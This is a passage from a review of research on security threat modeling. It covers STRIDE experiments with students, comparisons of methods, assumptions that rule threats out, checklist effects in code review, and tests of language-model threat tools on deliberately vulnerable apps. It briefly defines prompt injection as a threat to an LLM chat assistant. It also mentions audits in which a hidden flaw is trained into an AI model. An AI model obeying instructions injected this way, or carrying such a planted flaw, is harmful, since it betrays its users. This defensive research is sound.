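| 9 | 53 | 2 | 15 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| 6 | 38 | 22 | 5 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 22 | 38 | 6 | 0.79 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 18 | 44 | 3 | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| 8 | 16 | 44 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 15 | 45 | 4 | 0.79 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 15 | 45 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 13 | 47 | 2 | 0.87 | 0.22 |
| 7 | 13 | 48 | 4 | 0.76 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 8 | 52 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
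| Mean | 21.1 | 38.7 | 4.9 | 0.81 | 0.36 |

The authors had set a target of 0.8 for both precision and recall. Mean precision just reached it, though not by a statistically significant margin, while mean recall was 0.36, less than half the target. Even that overstates the typical team's recall, because the mean would be 0.29 without team 9.

Team 9's own assumptions may have raised its recall slightly. Teams could add assumptions if they justified them, and the examiners adjusted the list of applicable leaves to match. One team assumed that the platform had unlimited storage, which rules out some ways of denying service. This was probably team 9, the only team whose correct and missed threats add up to fewer than 60. Measured against 60 leaves, its recall would still be 0.88, by far the highest.

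Teams worked slowly, finding 1.8 correct threats per hour of searching and only 0.9 per hour once write-up time is included. Teams that spent longer did not find more. The teams also used a permitted shortcut, giving one example of each kind of threat instead of repeating it for every element. A full listing would have averaged 214 threats per team. At the students' pace, one analyst would have needed up to 26 working days for the largest diagram.

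Scandariato and colleagues found no particular threats that the teams kept forgetting under information disclosure and denial of service, the categories where they missed the most. They had the impression that the number of possibilities had overwhelmed the students, since the trees had as many as 16 leaves for information disclosure and 20 for denial of service. The students did not seem to notice how much they had missed. They rated the steps of the method as easy or of normal difficulty, and the teams that rated the search for threats as harder tended to find more threats.

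It makes sense to be careful with studies that ask people what they think of a method, because someone can find a method acceptable and still overlook most of the threats. In *Empirical assessment of the perception of graphical threat model acceptability* (2025), for example, 38 bachelor students tried three kinds of threat diagram and found two of them, attack-defense trees and a notation called CORAS, broadly acceptable.

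In the third year of the study, 16 students in four teams added authentication and authorization to the platform and then analysed the result. Their diagrams averaged 47 elements instead of 14. Precision fell to 0.76, recall to 0.31, and productivity to 0.5 correct threats per hour. Four teams are too few for a statistical conclusion, and only one expert marked their reports, but recall was evidently low for the more complex system too.

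These recall figures measure how much of a catalogue the students applied. Most missed more than half of the threats, although every threat they missed was in the book the instructors had told them to use. This is a poor result for known threats. The students were beginners, but team 9 showed that beginners can work through almost the whole catalogue.

The study cannot show whether STRIDE reaches new attacks. A team with perfect recall would have matched each applicable leaf to a place in the newspaper's platform, producing about 60 new instances of known threats. If a team had thought of a new class of attack, the examiners would have had to mark it as incorrect because it matched no leaf. There is little sign that this happened. Scandariato and colleagues examined the errors under repudiation, the category with the most, and found vague or unrealistic threats and others that the assumptions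 had already excluded. But they were looking for common mistakes, so they may not have reported an original idea that came up only once.

### Comparing one method with another

Users of attack trees and misuse cases rely less on a catalogue, so these methods might draw out ideas better. Opdahl and Sindre compared the two in 2009 with 63 students. According to Scandariato and colleagues' summary, attack trees might lead people to identify more threats, and the students preferred neither method. *Comparing attack trees and misuse cases in an industrial setting* (Karpati, Redda and colleagues, 2014) repeated the comparison with practitioners at their own workplace. Attack trees again tended to help people identify more threats, while misuse cases encouraged them to think of threats that belong to earlier stages of development. Karpati and colleagues therefore recommend using both.

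Opdahl and Sindre report only a tendency for attack trees to produce longer lists of threats, and it would be unwise to read more into it. An attack tree prompts the analyst for alternatives under every goal, which may be why the lists are longer. But Opdahl and Sindre did not assess whether the students' threats were correct or relevant. Without a reference list, original threats were not penalized, but an absurd attack counted as much as an ingenious one. A longer list could therefore contain more new attacks or only more incorrect or irrelevant ones.

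Scandariato and colleagues also summarise two other student experiments that compared misuse cases with similar techniques. The first, with 75 students, showed no significant difference between misuse cases and mal-activity diagrams, which model social engineering in business processes. The second, with 33 students, tested misuse case maps, which add the system's architecture. The maps led students to identify no more threats than ordinary misuse cases did, but significantly more countermeasures.

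STRIDE comes in two versions. In STRIDE per interaction, the analyst examines connections between elements, such as a control unit sending a command to a motor, instead of one element at a time. This might help with threats that arise where parts of a system meet, but the chart is larger, and people have considered this version more suitable for experts. Tuma and Scandariato compared the two versions in 2018 with 110 students, and Mbaka and Tuma (2022), in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, repeated the experiment with 45. These 45 students were taking master's courses in computer science and worked in pairs, apart from one group of three. They had about two hours to analyse a home monitoring system, half as long as the students in 2018.

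| Average per team | 2018, per element | 2018, per interaction | 2022, per element | 2022, per interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct threats | 14.3 | 11.6 | 5.3 | 5.9 |
| Incorrect threats | 14.2 | 15.0 | 11.3 | 9.5 |
| Precision | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Correct threats per hour | 4.35 | 3.27 | 2.5 | 3.57 |

STRIDE per element was slightly ahead in 2018 and STRIDE per interaction in 2022, but none of the differences in the table is statistically significant. The only significant difference in the 2018 experiment was in recall, which Mbaka and Tuma did not measure. They also tested whether the two versions were equivalent, meaning that they differed by no more than half a correct threat per hour and five percentage points of precision, but could not establish that. With 22 teams and such narrow margins, the experiment does not show whether the choice of version matters.

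Mbaka and Tuma made the reference list for the repetition by merging the separate lists that examiners in the 2018 experiment had for each team's diagram. To count as correct, a threat therefore had to resemble one the earlier examiners had accepted. The precision figures also partly reflect how well teams documented their threats. At least one team in each group listed many threats without a proper description or the assumptions behind them, and the marking scheme rejected these automatically, even where the category fitted the element. One pair finished with 7 correct threats and 63 incorrect ones.

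Mbaka and Tuma also describe an experiment in which Labunets and colleagues found that people identified threats more effectively with CORAS than with SREP, a text-based method. When the team repeated the experiment, the two methods were statistically equivalent in the quality of the threats and countermeasures.

Results varied far more between teams than between methods. In the 2022 experiment, the averages for the two versions of STRIDE differed by 0.6 correct threats, while individual pairs found between 0 and 10. In the Leuven study, ten teams with the same training, method and catalogue found between 8 and 53. Some of this variation must come from effort or luck, but it suggests that a threat list depends heavily on who writes it.

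The largest of these comparisons supports the same conclusion. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University tested STRIDE against Security Cards, the deck of brainstorming prompts, and Persona non Grata. Users of Persona non Grata invent a hostile person with motives, goals and skills, then work out how that person would misuse the system. In *Hybrid Thread Modeling Method*, Mead, Shull and colleagues (2020) date the work to the 2016 fiscal year. The most detailed account is in Mead's 2018 slides, *Adventures in Threat Modeling*.

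More than 250 people took part, from beginners to professionals. Each team learned one method and applied it to either an aircraft maintenance application or a drone system, then learned another method and applied it to the other system. The slides give results for 13 teams using STRIDE, 23 using Security Cards and 17 using Persona non Grata. The reference list consisted of the threat types professionals had identified.

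Carnegie Mellon University's *The Hybrid Threat Modeling Method* reports that teams using STRIDE had few false positives but gave inconsistent results, which seemed related to each team's makeup and background. Persona non Grata gave the most consistent results, but its users tended to find only some types of threat. Teams using Security Cards found almost all the types but also had many false positives.

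Mead also reports that no method led teams to report a majority of the valid threats, which somewhat qualifies the success of Security Cards. The two findings are compatible if "almost all" means that at least one team found each type, but that measure favours the method with the most teams. If every team, whatever its method, had a 10% chance of reporting a given type, the chance that at least one team reports it would be 1 − 0.9¹³, or about 75%, for 13 teams and 1 − 0.9²³, or about 91%, for 23 teams. The number of teams can't be the whole explanation, since the 17 Persona non Grata teams found a narrower range of threats than their number would suggest, but it may account for part of the lead over STRIDE.

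The Institute concluded that one team's list was not enough. It had 108 students, in teams of three or four, write hostile personas for the drone system, and developed a procedure for merging their lists. It also combined elements of all three methods into a hybrid and tried it on a real, medium-sized project. The project's managers had the method adapted to their interests, and Mead writes in *Threat Modeling Research and Machine Learning* that the case could not support general conclusions.

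All these experiments compare methods with each other, so they do not show what people would have found without a method. The closest evidence comes from the third year of the Leuven study, when the four teams had to write security requirements for authentication and authorization before they used STRIDE. They wrote almost nothing about authentication and assumed that the platform had some way to identify its users. After the STRIDE analysis, they often asked how customers could be sure they had reached the real publisher, and required secure channels for passwords, time limits on sessions and monitoring for attempts to guess a login.

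The students were attempting the problem for the second time and there was no comparison group, so Scandariato and colleagues offer the observation only as a starting point for a proper experiment. Still, it fits the replay attack at Fabrikam, where the method also helped analysts notice threats they had overlooked. In both cases, security professionals had known about those threats for years.

### Threats outside the reference list

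Some methods in the Institute's comparison led teams to many types of threat that the professionals had not named. Mead notes that these may be false positives "or just unusual". The difference is crucial for Security Cards, which are meant to help people think of unusual attacks. The cards may have encouraged students to write down nonsense, or helped them think of some real threats that the professionals had not. The Institute's summary calls the extra threats false positives, but the slides leave the question open, and a comparison with the professionals' list cannot settle it.

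Even a valid threat that isn't on the list might be an old one. Mead's example of a hostile persona is Mike, a former contractor who resents a town for refusing him a job, steals radio equipment and makes the pumping stations release sewage. She based him on Vitek Boden, who was convicted of doing much the same in Maroochy Shire, Queensland, Australia, in 2000. A team that learns about Mike in training may well think of disgruntled contractors when it studies a drone. The team would be usefully applying a known attack to another kind of system, but an examiner who hadn't seen the example could mistake it for a new attack.

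Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, judged each threat on its merits. They observed two teams of automotive industry experts, one of three people and one of four, analysing a phone app that updates the software in a vehicle's control units. One team used ordinary STRIDE per element. The other used an extension called eSTRIDE, in which analysts first mark the most important assets on the diagram, then follow them through the system and skip the parts that matter less. After a training session, each team had two three-hour sessions.

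The first author assessed each reported threat without a reference list, checking whether it was in the right place, was consistent with the team's assumptions, and came with a realistic attack scenario or a specific vulnerability. Experts from the company then validated her assessment.

| Threats | STRIDE team | eSTRIDE team | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| High priority | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Medium priority | 2 | 1 | 0 |
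| Low priority | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| All correct threats | 12 | 13 | 6 |
| Too little information to judge | 15 | 0 | |

The totals are nearly equal, but the eSTRIDE team found all four of the STRIDE team's high-priority threats and four more. The STRIDE team listed 27 threats and finished about an hour early, but for more than half of them it didn't explain how an attacker could carry out the attack. For example, it wrote that "the phone can be hacked", while the eSTRIDE team described what data an attacker could collect and how they could use it. One of the four high-priority threats that the STRIDE team failed to establish was among its vague entries. If the threats had been marked by category, as is usual, the STRIDE team might have looked twice as productive as the eSTRIDE team.

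Only one team used each method, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of eSTRIDE from the effect of the people who used it. The eSTRIDE team had an extra member, a trainee, and Tuma and colleagues suspect that team dynamics explain some of the differences in how the two groups worked. The small overlap between the teams' results is more informative. Of the 19 correct threats they found, only 6 were found by both teams. The STRIDE team missed 7 and the eSTRIDE team missed 6.

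A method that biologists use to count fish gives a rough estimate of how many threats both teams missed. Biologists mark and release one catch, then count the marked fish in the next. The eSTRIDE team found 6 of the STRIDE team's 12 threats, or half. If it found half of all the threats, its 13 imply a total of 26, which leaves 7 that neither team found. This assumes that every threat was equally easy to find and that the teams' chances of finding it were independent. Neither is quite true, since everyone tends to find the obvious threats and eSTRIDE deliberately skips parts of the system. More importantly, the estimate covers only threats that teams like these have some chance of finding, so the 7 would not include an attack that no expert in the industry could have thought of.

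Under this marking scheme, analysts could have received credit for finding a new class of attack, which a comparison with the leaves of a catalogue would not allow. But Tuma and colleagues graded the threats by priority, not novelty, and withheld details of the system for confidentiality, so readers cannot tell whether any of the 19 belonged to a new class.

### Threats that analysts assume away

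Analysts can also rule out threats before they begin to search. In *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling*, Van Landuyt and Joosen (2021) collected 640 assumptions from 96 STRIDE models of the same system, an online service that produces and delivers documents such as invoices and payslips. Master's students wrote 91 of the models in two-and-a-half-hour sessions, and experts wrote the other five. All participants received the same data flow diagram and, to save time, left out denial of service and elevation of privilege.

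The students wrote down almost as many assumptions (602) as threats (630). Van Landuyt and Joosen classified each assumption by its effect on the threat model.

| Effect of the assumption | Students (602) | Experts (38) |
|---|---|---|
| Excludes threats | 58% | 74% |
| Explains why a threat applies | 24% | 18% |
| Changes a threat's priority | 16% | 3% |
| Unclear | 2% | 5% |

Assuming that encryption keys are stored safely, for example, excludes every threat that begins with a stolen key. The experts excluded threats more often than the students did, but 38 assumptions from five people are too few to establish a general difference. Analysts have to exclude some threats because a full chart produces so many. The short session may have led participants to exclude more, though Van Landuyt and Joosen argue that analysts in industry work under similar pressure.

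The study had no reference list of threats, and the researchers did not grade the students' threats, so precision and recall are unknown. They did check the students' 602 assumptions for plausibility and rejected only 39, but these came from 23 students, a quarter of the group. One student dismissed a real information disclosure threat by assuming that the service's delivery reports contained nothing useful to an attacker, although the reports reveal who has received and read a document.

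Assumptions like these create out-of-model attacks, including well-known ones. If the clinic assumes that nobody can break into the network carrying its reminders, its attack tree loses a whole branch, and careful work on the other branches will not restore it. A second team using the same catalogue may find a leaf that the first team missed through fatigue, but it will skip the threats on the missing branch if it accepts the assumption.

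Only about 9% of the students' assumptions referred to attackers, and fewer than half of those did so explicitly. Yet what the attacker can do may decide whether an analysis finds anything. The attack Lowe found, for example, depended on Ivan being a legitimate user. About 70% of the assumptions stated a condition, such as "Passwords are encrypted", without mentioning its effect on the threats. If the condition turns out to be false, a reader of the threat model cannot tell which threats to reconsider. Van Landuyt and Joosen recommend that analysts record which threats each assumption excludes and why, so that they can return to those threats when the assumption fails.

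## Experiments: whether a checklist widens or narrows the search

At Fabrikam, a catalogue led four security professionals to a replay attack they had missed. But a catalogue might also narrow the search, because an analyst who has checked all 60 threats on a list may feel finished and not look for others.

The knowledge hypothesis is that a list helps its users find more threats by supplying facts they lack or have forgotten. Under the attention hypothesis, a list draws users' attention to its entries and away from everything else. Both could be true of the same list.

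| Hypothesis | Threats on the list | Threats not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| A list supplies knowledge | Users find more, especially beginners | Little change |
| A list directs attention | Users find more | Users find fewer |

Both hypotheses predict that people with a checklist will find more of the threats it lists, so an experiment that counts only listed threats, as the Leuven study did, cannot show which hypothesis is right. A list might even widen the search if its entries suggest similar ideas, as prompts such as Security Cards are meant to do.

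### A fault tree with missing branches

Attack trees descend from fault trees, and psychologists have tested how people judge a fault tree that leaves things out. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) used a tree of reasons a car might fail to start. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), a paper on risk perception, also describes the experiment.

The full tree had six named branches: the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism. A seventh branch covered "all other problems". One group of college students saw this tree, a second saw it without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and a third saw it without the battery, fuel and other engine branches. For every 100 trips delayed because a car would not start, the students estimated how many delays each branch caused.

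Ignition problems delay just as many cars when the tree leaves them out, so students who weren't shown that branch should have counted those delays under "all other problems". Students with the full tree attributed 7.8 delays in 100 to other problems, and 39 to starting, ignition and mischief combined. Students whose tree lacked those three branches should therefore have attributed 7.8 + 39 = 46.8 delays to other problems, but they attributed only about double the original 7.8, or roughly 16. They thus assigned about 8 of the 39 delays to other problems and the other 31 or so to the battery, the fuel system and the engine, which were still on the tree.

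The students made this mistake even though the instructions warned them that the named categories probably did not cover all possibilities, a warning that many threat models omit.

Slovic and colleagues report that a second study replicated the result. In that study, people who saw a shortened tree also judged the car less likely to fail at all. If the same happens in security, managers who read a short threat model will think the system is safer than those who read a longer one.

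The researchers repeated the experiment with professional car mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average, and found them almost as insensitive to the missing branches as lay people. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later paper comparing experts with lay people, reports that those who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, though they still did not adjust fully for what was missing.

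In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations:

- Availability: causes that are not on the page come to mind less easily, so people think they are rarer.
- Ambiguity: the boundaries between branches are unclear, so people put a missing cause under a heading they can see.
- Credibility: people trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important.

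The researchers varied the credibility of the story that came with the tree, and separately observed which causes people came up with. They concluded that availability was responsible and ambiguity added to it, but credibility played no part. In practice, a stronger warning about the tree's gaps would help with misplaced trust, but it would do much less for a reader who accepts that something is missing and cannot think what it is.

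People may also start by giving each category an equal share, which is about 14 delays in 100 with seven categories and 25 with four. A student who leaned towards equal shares would give "all other problems" a higher figure on the shorter tree without thinking of any missing cause. Fischhoff and colleagues found that a branch seems more important when people see it in two pieces, which fits this explanation. If the explanation is right, even the small increase in "all other problems" overstates how much the students noticed was missing.

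The experiment supports the attention hypothesis, but the students only estimated how much the tree left out. They did not have to name the missing causes, and someone who badly underestimates those causes might still name several when asked. The result bears most directly on when analysts stop looking, since an analyst who thinks that only 16% of the danger lies outside the list has less reason to continue than one who thinks 47% does.

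The other reservation is that the missing causes, such as ignition trouble, were ones mechanics deal with routinely. The security equivalent is a known attack that the list omits. The experiment does not test whether anyone can think of an unknown cause, although a list that leads mechanics to overlook the ignition is unlikely to help with that.

Slovic and colleagues connect such errors with Kates's 1962 research on people living on flood plains. Managers seemed to treat the losses from recent floods as the most they should worry about, which Kates blamed on an inability to imagine floods that had never happened. A threat catalogue also records past events, so analysts could easily treat it as a limit in the same way.

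The findings also raise a doubt about Schneier's advice to pass an attack tree to someone else for additions, because the second person, like the students, starts with an incomplete tree. It might be better for both people to draw their own trees and then merge them, though they would duplicate some work.

### Checklists in code review

In code review, programmers read a colleague's changes before they become part of the product. The task is narrower than threat modeling because reviewers look for flaws in finished code instead of possible attacks on a design. But researchers can easily plant a flaw in code and count how many people find it.

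Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) did this in *Less is More*, with 150 participants, most of them working software engineers. Participants reviewed 160 lines of Java that registered users for a website and contained two planted flaws. If a database query failed, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an old algorithm that attackers can now break.

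Braz and colleagues randomly assigned the participants to four groups. One group received no instructions about security. The other three groups learned that the researchers were interested in security problems, and two of these also had to answer the questions on a checklist one by one. The longer checklist had 22 items, which the researchers adapted from a 78-item list by OWASP, a foundation that publishes security guidance for programmers. The shorter checklist had only the seven items relevant to this code. Both included an item for each planted flaw.

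| Group | People | Found the password in the log | Found the weak algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Instruction to look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Instruction and 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Instruction and 7-item checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

The instruction made a large difference. Braz and colleagues say that it made people eight times more likely to find a flaw, but this figure is a ratio of odds, which exaggerates the change if read as a ratio of probabilities. The 33 people without the instruction had 66 chances to find a flaw and succeeded in 8, or 12%. The other groups succeeded in 127 of 234, or 54%, which is about four and a half times the rate.

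The researchers detected no added benefit from the checklists. Even with a list of seven questions, two of them about the planted flaws, more than half of the participants did not notice that the program was writing passwords to a log. However, the experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. The group with the short checklist did 7 percentage points better on the weak algorithm than the group with only the instruction, with a rough 95% confidence interval from 13 points worse to 28 points better.

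The participants' explanations show why a checklist can fail even for a flaw it covers. Some had noticed the flaw before they looked at the list, and others ignored the list. Most of those who missed the weak algorithm despite having a checklist blamed a lack of knowledge. One had considered MD5 and judged it a good choice. The checklist item had led this reviewer to the right line of code, but recognizing the flaw required knowing that MD5 was broken. A few participants looked up what they didn't know, including one who searched Google for MD5's strength.

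This suggests a refinement of the knowledge hypothesis. A reviewer gains little from a short checklist question that they cannot answer. The question about replay was enough at Fabrikam, where the readers were security professionals, but a beginner might need a catalogue that explains each attack and gives examples. The Leuven students, however, had a whole book of threat trees and still missed most of the applicable leaves, so longer explanations alone do not solve the problem.

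The group without security instructions also provides some indirect support for the attention hypothesis. One participant who missed the password in the log reported "optimizing for code structure/readability/architecture instead of security". Some of these reviewers knew enough to find a flaw but were looking for something else. In an earlier experiment by Braz and other colleagues, many developers who had overlooked a common vulnerability found it once they knew the code contained one. If thinking about readability can make reviewers overlook a familiar flaw, working through a checklist could presumably make them overlook an unlisted one.

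Braz and colleagues could not observe how a checklist affects the search for unlisted flaws, because both planted flaws were on both checklists and they had tried to remove every other problem from the code. Their results would have been the same even if the checklists had made users miss every unlisted flaw.

The earlier research that Braz and colleagues review is mixed. Oladele and Adedayo found that undergraduates with a checklist detected more problems and raised half as many false alarms as those who read without one. Akinola and Osofisan, who also studied students, found no significant difference in efficiency between the two ways of reading. Two studies of software requirements found no significant difference in the number of defects people detected. All of these studies compare a checklist with ordinary reading. A checklist about security also tells its readers to think about security,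 so this comparison can't separate the effect of the list from the effect of the instruction. Braz and colleagues had an extra group that received the instruction but no list. Without that group, the whole rise from 12% to 54% would have seemed to come from the checklists.

Smarjov studied the OWASP checklist using reports on HackerOne, where outsiders report vulnerabilities to companies. According to Braz and colleagues' summary, the likelihood of finding a new vulnerability was 2.92 times higher if the developers had not followed the checklist. Developers who fill in checklists may be more careful in other ways, so the checklist may not have caused the difference. "New" presumably means that nobody had reported the vulnerability before, which does not make it a new class of attack.

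### When part of a list blocks the rest

Memory research offers a more specific reason to expect a list to narrow the search. In a typical experiment, people study a list of words and later try to recall it. Some see a few of the words as hints. They usually recall fewer of the remaining words than people who see no hints, an effect psychologists call part-list cueing.

Researchers disagree about why the hints impair recall. One explanation is that the hints strengthen the memory of the words they show, which then keep coming to mind in place of the others. Another is that people have their own order for recalling a list, and the hints disrupt it. A catalogue might affect an analyst in either way. Someone who has just read twenty ways to tamper with data may keep thinking of variations on them, or may abandon a line of thought that was leading to a different attack.

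The participants in these experiments are only loosely comparable to analysts. They work from memory alone, whereas an analyst has a diagram and documentation, and can look things up. The clinic's diagram shows a flow from the booking process to the patient whether or not the analyst remembers an attack on such flows. An analyst can also return to the system the next day without the catalogue. These aids should weaken the effect, but experiments with word lists cannot show by how much.

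Part-list cueing also affects only the recall of things people have already learned. A catalogue could make an analyst forget an attack from a previous job and so miss a transferred class. It cannot block a new class this way, because a new class is not in anyone's memory. It might still interfere with the memories an analyst would have used to construct the new attack, but these experiments provide no evidence of that.

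One precaution that takes little effort is to search without the catalogue first and write down the results before opening it. The professionals at Fabrikam worked in this order, so the catalogue could add the replay attack but could not take away anything they had already found. Two security engineers who helped Braz and colleagues prepare their experiment also read the code before the checklist, and both identified the two planted flaws. The catalogue may still narrow a second search made after reading it, but by then the analyst has a record of the first.

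### The missing experiment

None of these experiments measures how a checklist affects the search for an attack that is not on it. To measure this, researchers would plant two attacks in the same system, one from a class on the checklist and one from a class it omits. They would tell every participant to look for security problems, so that the effect of this instruction could not be mistaken for an effect of the checklist. One group would have no checklist, another would have it from the start, and a third would receive it halfway through.

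If the list narrows attention, people who have it from the start will find the unlisted attack less often than people with no list. If the list only supplies knowledge, the two groups will find that attack about equally often. The group that receives the list halfway through would show whether the order of work matters. Each version of the system would also need a second checklist that includes the unlisted attack and leaves out the listed one, because otherwise the unlisted attack might just be harder to find.

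The experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose 46% of people without a checklist find the unlisted attack, the same share as found the password in the log, and a checklist reduces this to 26%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about 90 people per group, more than twice as many as Braz and colleagues had. Detecting a smaller drop would take more people.

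In *Security Risk Assessment Methods*, Labunets (2016) compared several methods and concluded that catalogues of threats and defences are one factor that can affect how well a method works. Follow-up experiments tested catalogues with students and with professionals in air traffic management. Among the professionals, Labunets compared people without security expertise who had a catalogue with security experts who had none, and also compared experts with and without a catalogue. A design like this can separate what a catalogue adds for people without security expertise from what it adds for experts.

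Experts rated the quality of the participants' threats, which avoids counting every unlisted threat as an error. But a quality rating alone does not show whether a participant took a threat from the catalogue or thought of it independently. Researchers could learn this by matching each threat to the catalogue and reporting the unmatched ones separately, which would be useful in any catalogue experiment, even one without a planted attack.

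An experiment that plants an attack can test only limited novelty, because whoever plants the attack must already know it. The same limit applies to auditing exercises in which one team trains a hidden flaw into an AI model for other teams to find. Even if an attack is absent from the checklist, participants may know it from elsewhere, and in that case finding it would show memory or transfer rather than invention. To test for a new class, researchers could ask participants to examine a system vulnerable to an attack that the researchers had discovered but not yet published. They would have to run the experiment before publication, after which the attack could enter the next edition of the catalogue.

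## Benchmarks: threat lists made by software and language models

Students at Leuven missed most of the threats that applied to their system, even though they had a book of threat trees to consult. A program could check every leaf of those trees against every element of a diagram without stopping early. If the students mainly lacked diligence, automation should solve that problem, but it would not by itself find attacks that the book leaves out. Software is also easier to test than people, because researchers can run it on the same system many times, whereas a person remembers the answers.

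### From a diagram to a list of threats

Older tools compare a data flow diagram that the user draws with a library of rules, each of which pairs a pattern with a threat. *I'm Getting Information that I Can Act on Now* (Jawad, Assal and Jaskolka, 2024) describes two free examples. The Microsoft Threat Modeling Tool applies its rules to each interaction between two elements, and OWASP Threat Dragon applies them to one element at a time. According to *ThreatForest* (2026), Threat Dragon selects ready-made STRIDE threats by element type and by whether a flow crosses a trust boundary.

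For the clinic, a rule might be "if an external entity sends data to a process across a trust boundary, report that an attacker could pretend to be that entity". The patient's request to the booking process matches, so the tool fills in the names and prints "An attacker could pretend to be the patient". Apart from the name, it would print the same sentence for any website with customers. Jawad and colleagues showed reports from both tools to 15 people, mostly software engineers and security experts. They wanted detailed threats and remedies, but some entries contained little more than "A generic tampering threat".

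A rule-based tool reports every threat in its library whose triggering pattern appears in the diagram, and no others. Suppose the clinic adds a chat assistant built on a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. The diagram would show the assistant as one more process, so Threat Dragon would suggest the usual threats to a process. Unless somebody had added a rule for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads, the tool would miss it.

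Newer tools use a language model to list the threats. One is ThreMoLIA, which a group at the Blekinge Institute of Technology in Sweden designed for applications that contain a language model. *ThreMoLIA* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2025) describes the following steps.

1. The users supply a data flow diagram, design documents and any earlier threat models.
2. The tool converts these documents into vectors, lists of numbers that place texts on similar subjects close together. Threat catalogues go into the same database.
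3. It converts the user's request in the same way and retrieves the documents with the nearest vectors.
4. It combines those documents with standing instructions for threat modeling, and the language model writes a list of threats.
5. It checks the format and content of the list and gives it a score, so that users can decide whether to refine their request.

A language model can tailor a generic threat from a catalogue to a specific system. *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*, by Verreydt, Van Landuyt and colleagues, compares two entries for a face-recognition system. The STRIDE chart gives "User can be spoofed", while a language model wrote that an attacker could get past the check with a high-quality photograph or video of the user. The second entry is much more useful to a designer, but it describes a new instance of a familiar class of attack.

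The tools sometimes fail to fit a general threat to the system being analysed. The same system stores each face as a feature vector, a list of measurements, and ChatGPT warned that attackers might try one vector after another. This is the standard warning about password guessing, with one word changed. Another tool, STRIDE-GPT, listed a defence as a threat when it advised logging all successful and failed login attempts. Verreydt and colleagues describe both entries as "mindlessly repeating common security knowledge".

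Jedrzejewski and colleagues warn that if the tool retrieves too much, important details may get lost or cut off, so it has to be selective. Selecting the nearest texts probably makes the tool less likely to retrieve transferred classes, because a catalogue entry about an attack that nobody has connected with booking systems will tend to lie further from the clinic's documents than an entry about stolen passwords.

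A language model also has a second catalogue, which is what it learned in training. In an early trial, Jedrzejewski and colleagues gave ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo a description of a simple application and no database to search. It still referred to two published catalogues of attacks on AI systems, OWASP's top ten for language model applications and ATLAS, which the American non-profit MITRE maintains. An examiner can check whether an attack is in a rule library by reading the whole library, but nobody can check a language model this way. When a model lists a surprising attack, it is therefore hard to tell whether it derived the attack or reproduced it from its training data.

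### The VulnBank test

In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) compared ThreMoLIA with the Microsoft tool on two applications that other people had built with deliberate flaws for security testers to practise on. They scored 7 flaws in AzureGoat, a cloud application. VulnBank, a bank's website, has 63 flaws, 10 of them in a customer support feature that uses AI.

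Both tools received the architecture, a data flow diagram and descriptions, but not the list of flaws. ThreMoLIA used the language model GPT-5, and the researchers combined the results of three runs of each configuration. Zero-shot runs on VulnBank received only the basic description, and one-shot and two-shot runs received progressively more of the project's documentation. An expert marked a flaw as covered if at least one threat described it or the condition that made it exploitable.

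| Application | Tool and configuration | Flaws covered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AzureGoat | Microsoft tool | 4 of 7 | 57% |
| AzureGoat | ThreMoLIA, zero-shot | 7 of 7 | 100% |
| VulnBank | Microsoft tool | 35 of 63 | 56% |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, zero-shot | 46 of 63 | 73% |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, one-shot | 54 of 63 | 86% |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, two-shot | 52 of 63 | 83% |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, one-shot and two-shot merged | 58 of 63 | 92% |

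The Microsoft tool covered every VulnBank flaw in session management and in the code that runs in the customer's browser. It covered none of the 10 flaws in the AI feature, while ThreMoLIA's merged list covered all of them.

Those 10 flaws show the benefit of an up-to-date catalogue and are not discoveries. ThreMoLIA's sources include MITRE ATLAS and OWASP's top ten for language model applications, which begins with prompt injection. The Microsoft tool lacked a relevant catalogue, and Jedrzejewski and colleagues had already noted that it was not adapted to such threats.

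Even a perfect score on VulnBank would show only that a tool can find new instances of known kinds of flaws, because all 63 flaws were planted by someone who already knew about them.

Rule-based tools can have their catalogues updated too. Jawad and colleagues cite research showing that most threat modeling tools let users extend the catalogue. New categories can also be added. *ASTRIDE* (2025) adds a seventh category to STRIDE for attacks on AI agents. In each case, someone who has heard of the attack must write the addition.

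Adamov and colleagues report no run of the Microsoft tool with rules for AI threats, and none of ThreMoLIA without its AI lists. These two runs would have helped to separate the effect of the catalogue from that of the language model. Even without the lists, GPT-5 could probably have named prompt injection from its training data, so a strict test would need an attack class published after the training ended.

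The missing AI rules don't account for the whole difference. With the AI feature excluded, the Microsoft tool covered 35 of 53 flaws (66%) and ThreMoLIA's merged list covered 48 (91%). On AzureGoat, the Microsoft tool missed cross-site scripting, one of the best-known attacks on websites, in which an attacker runs a malicious script in another user's browser. ThreMoLIA may have benefited from having OWASP's general top ten among its sources, or from being able to write threats specific to the application. But it also had more attempts, since its merged list draws on six runs and the Microsoft tool ran once.

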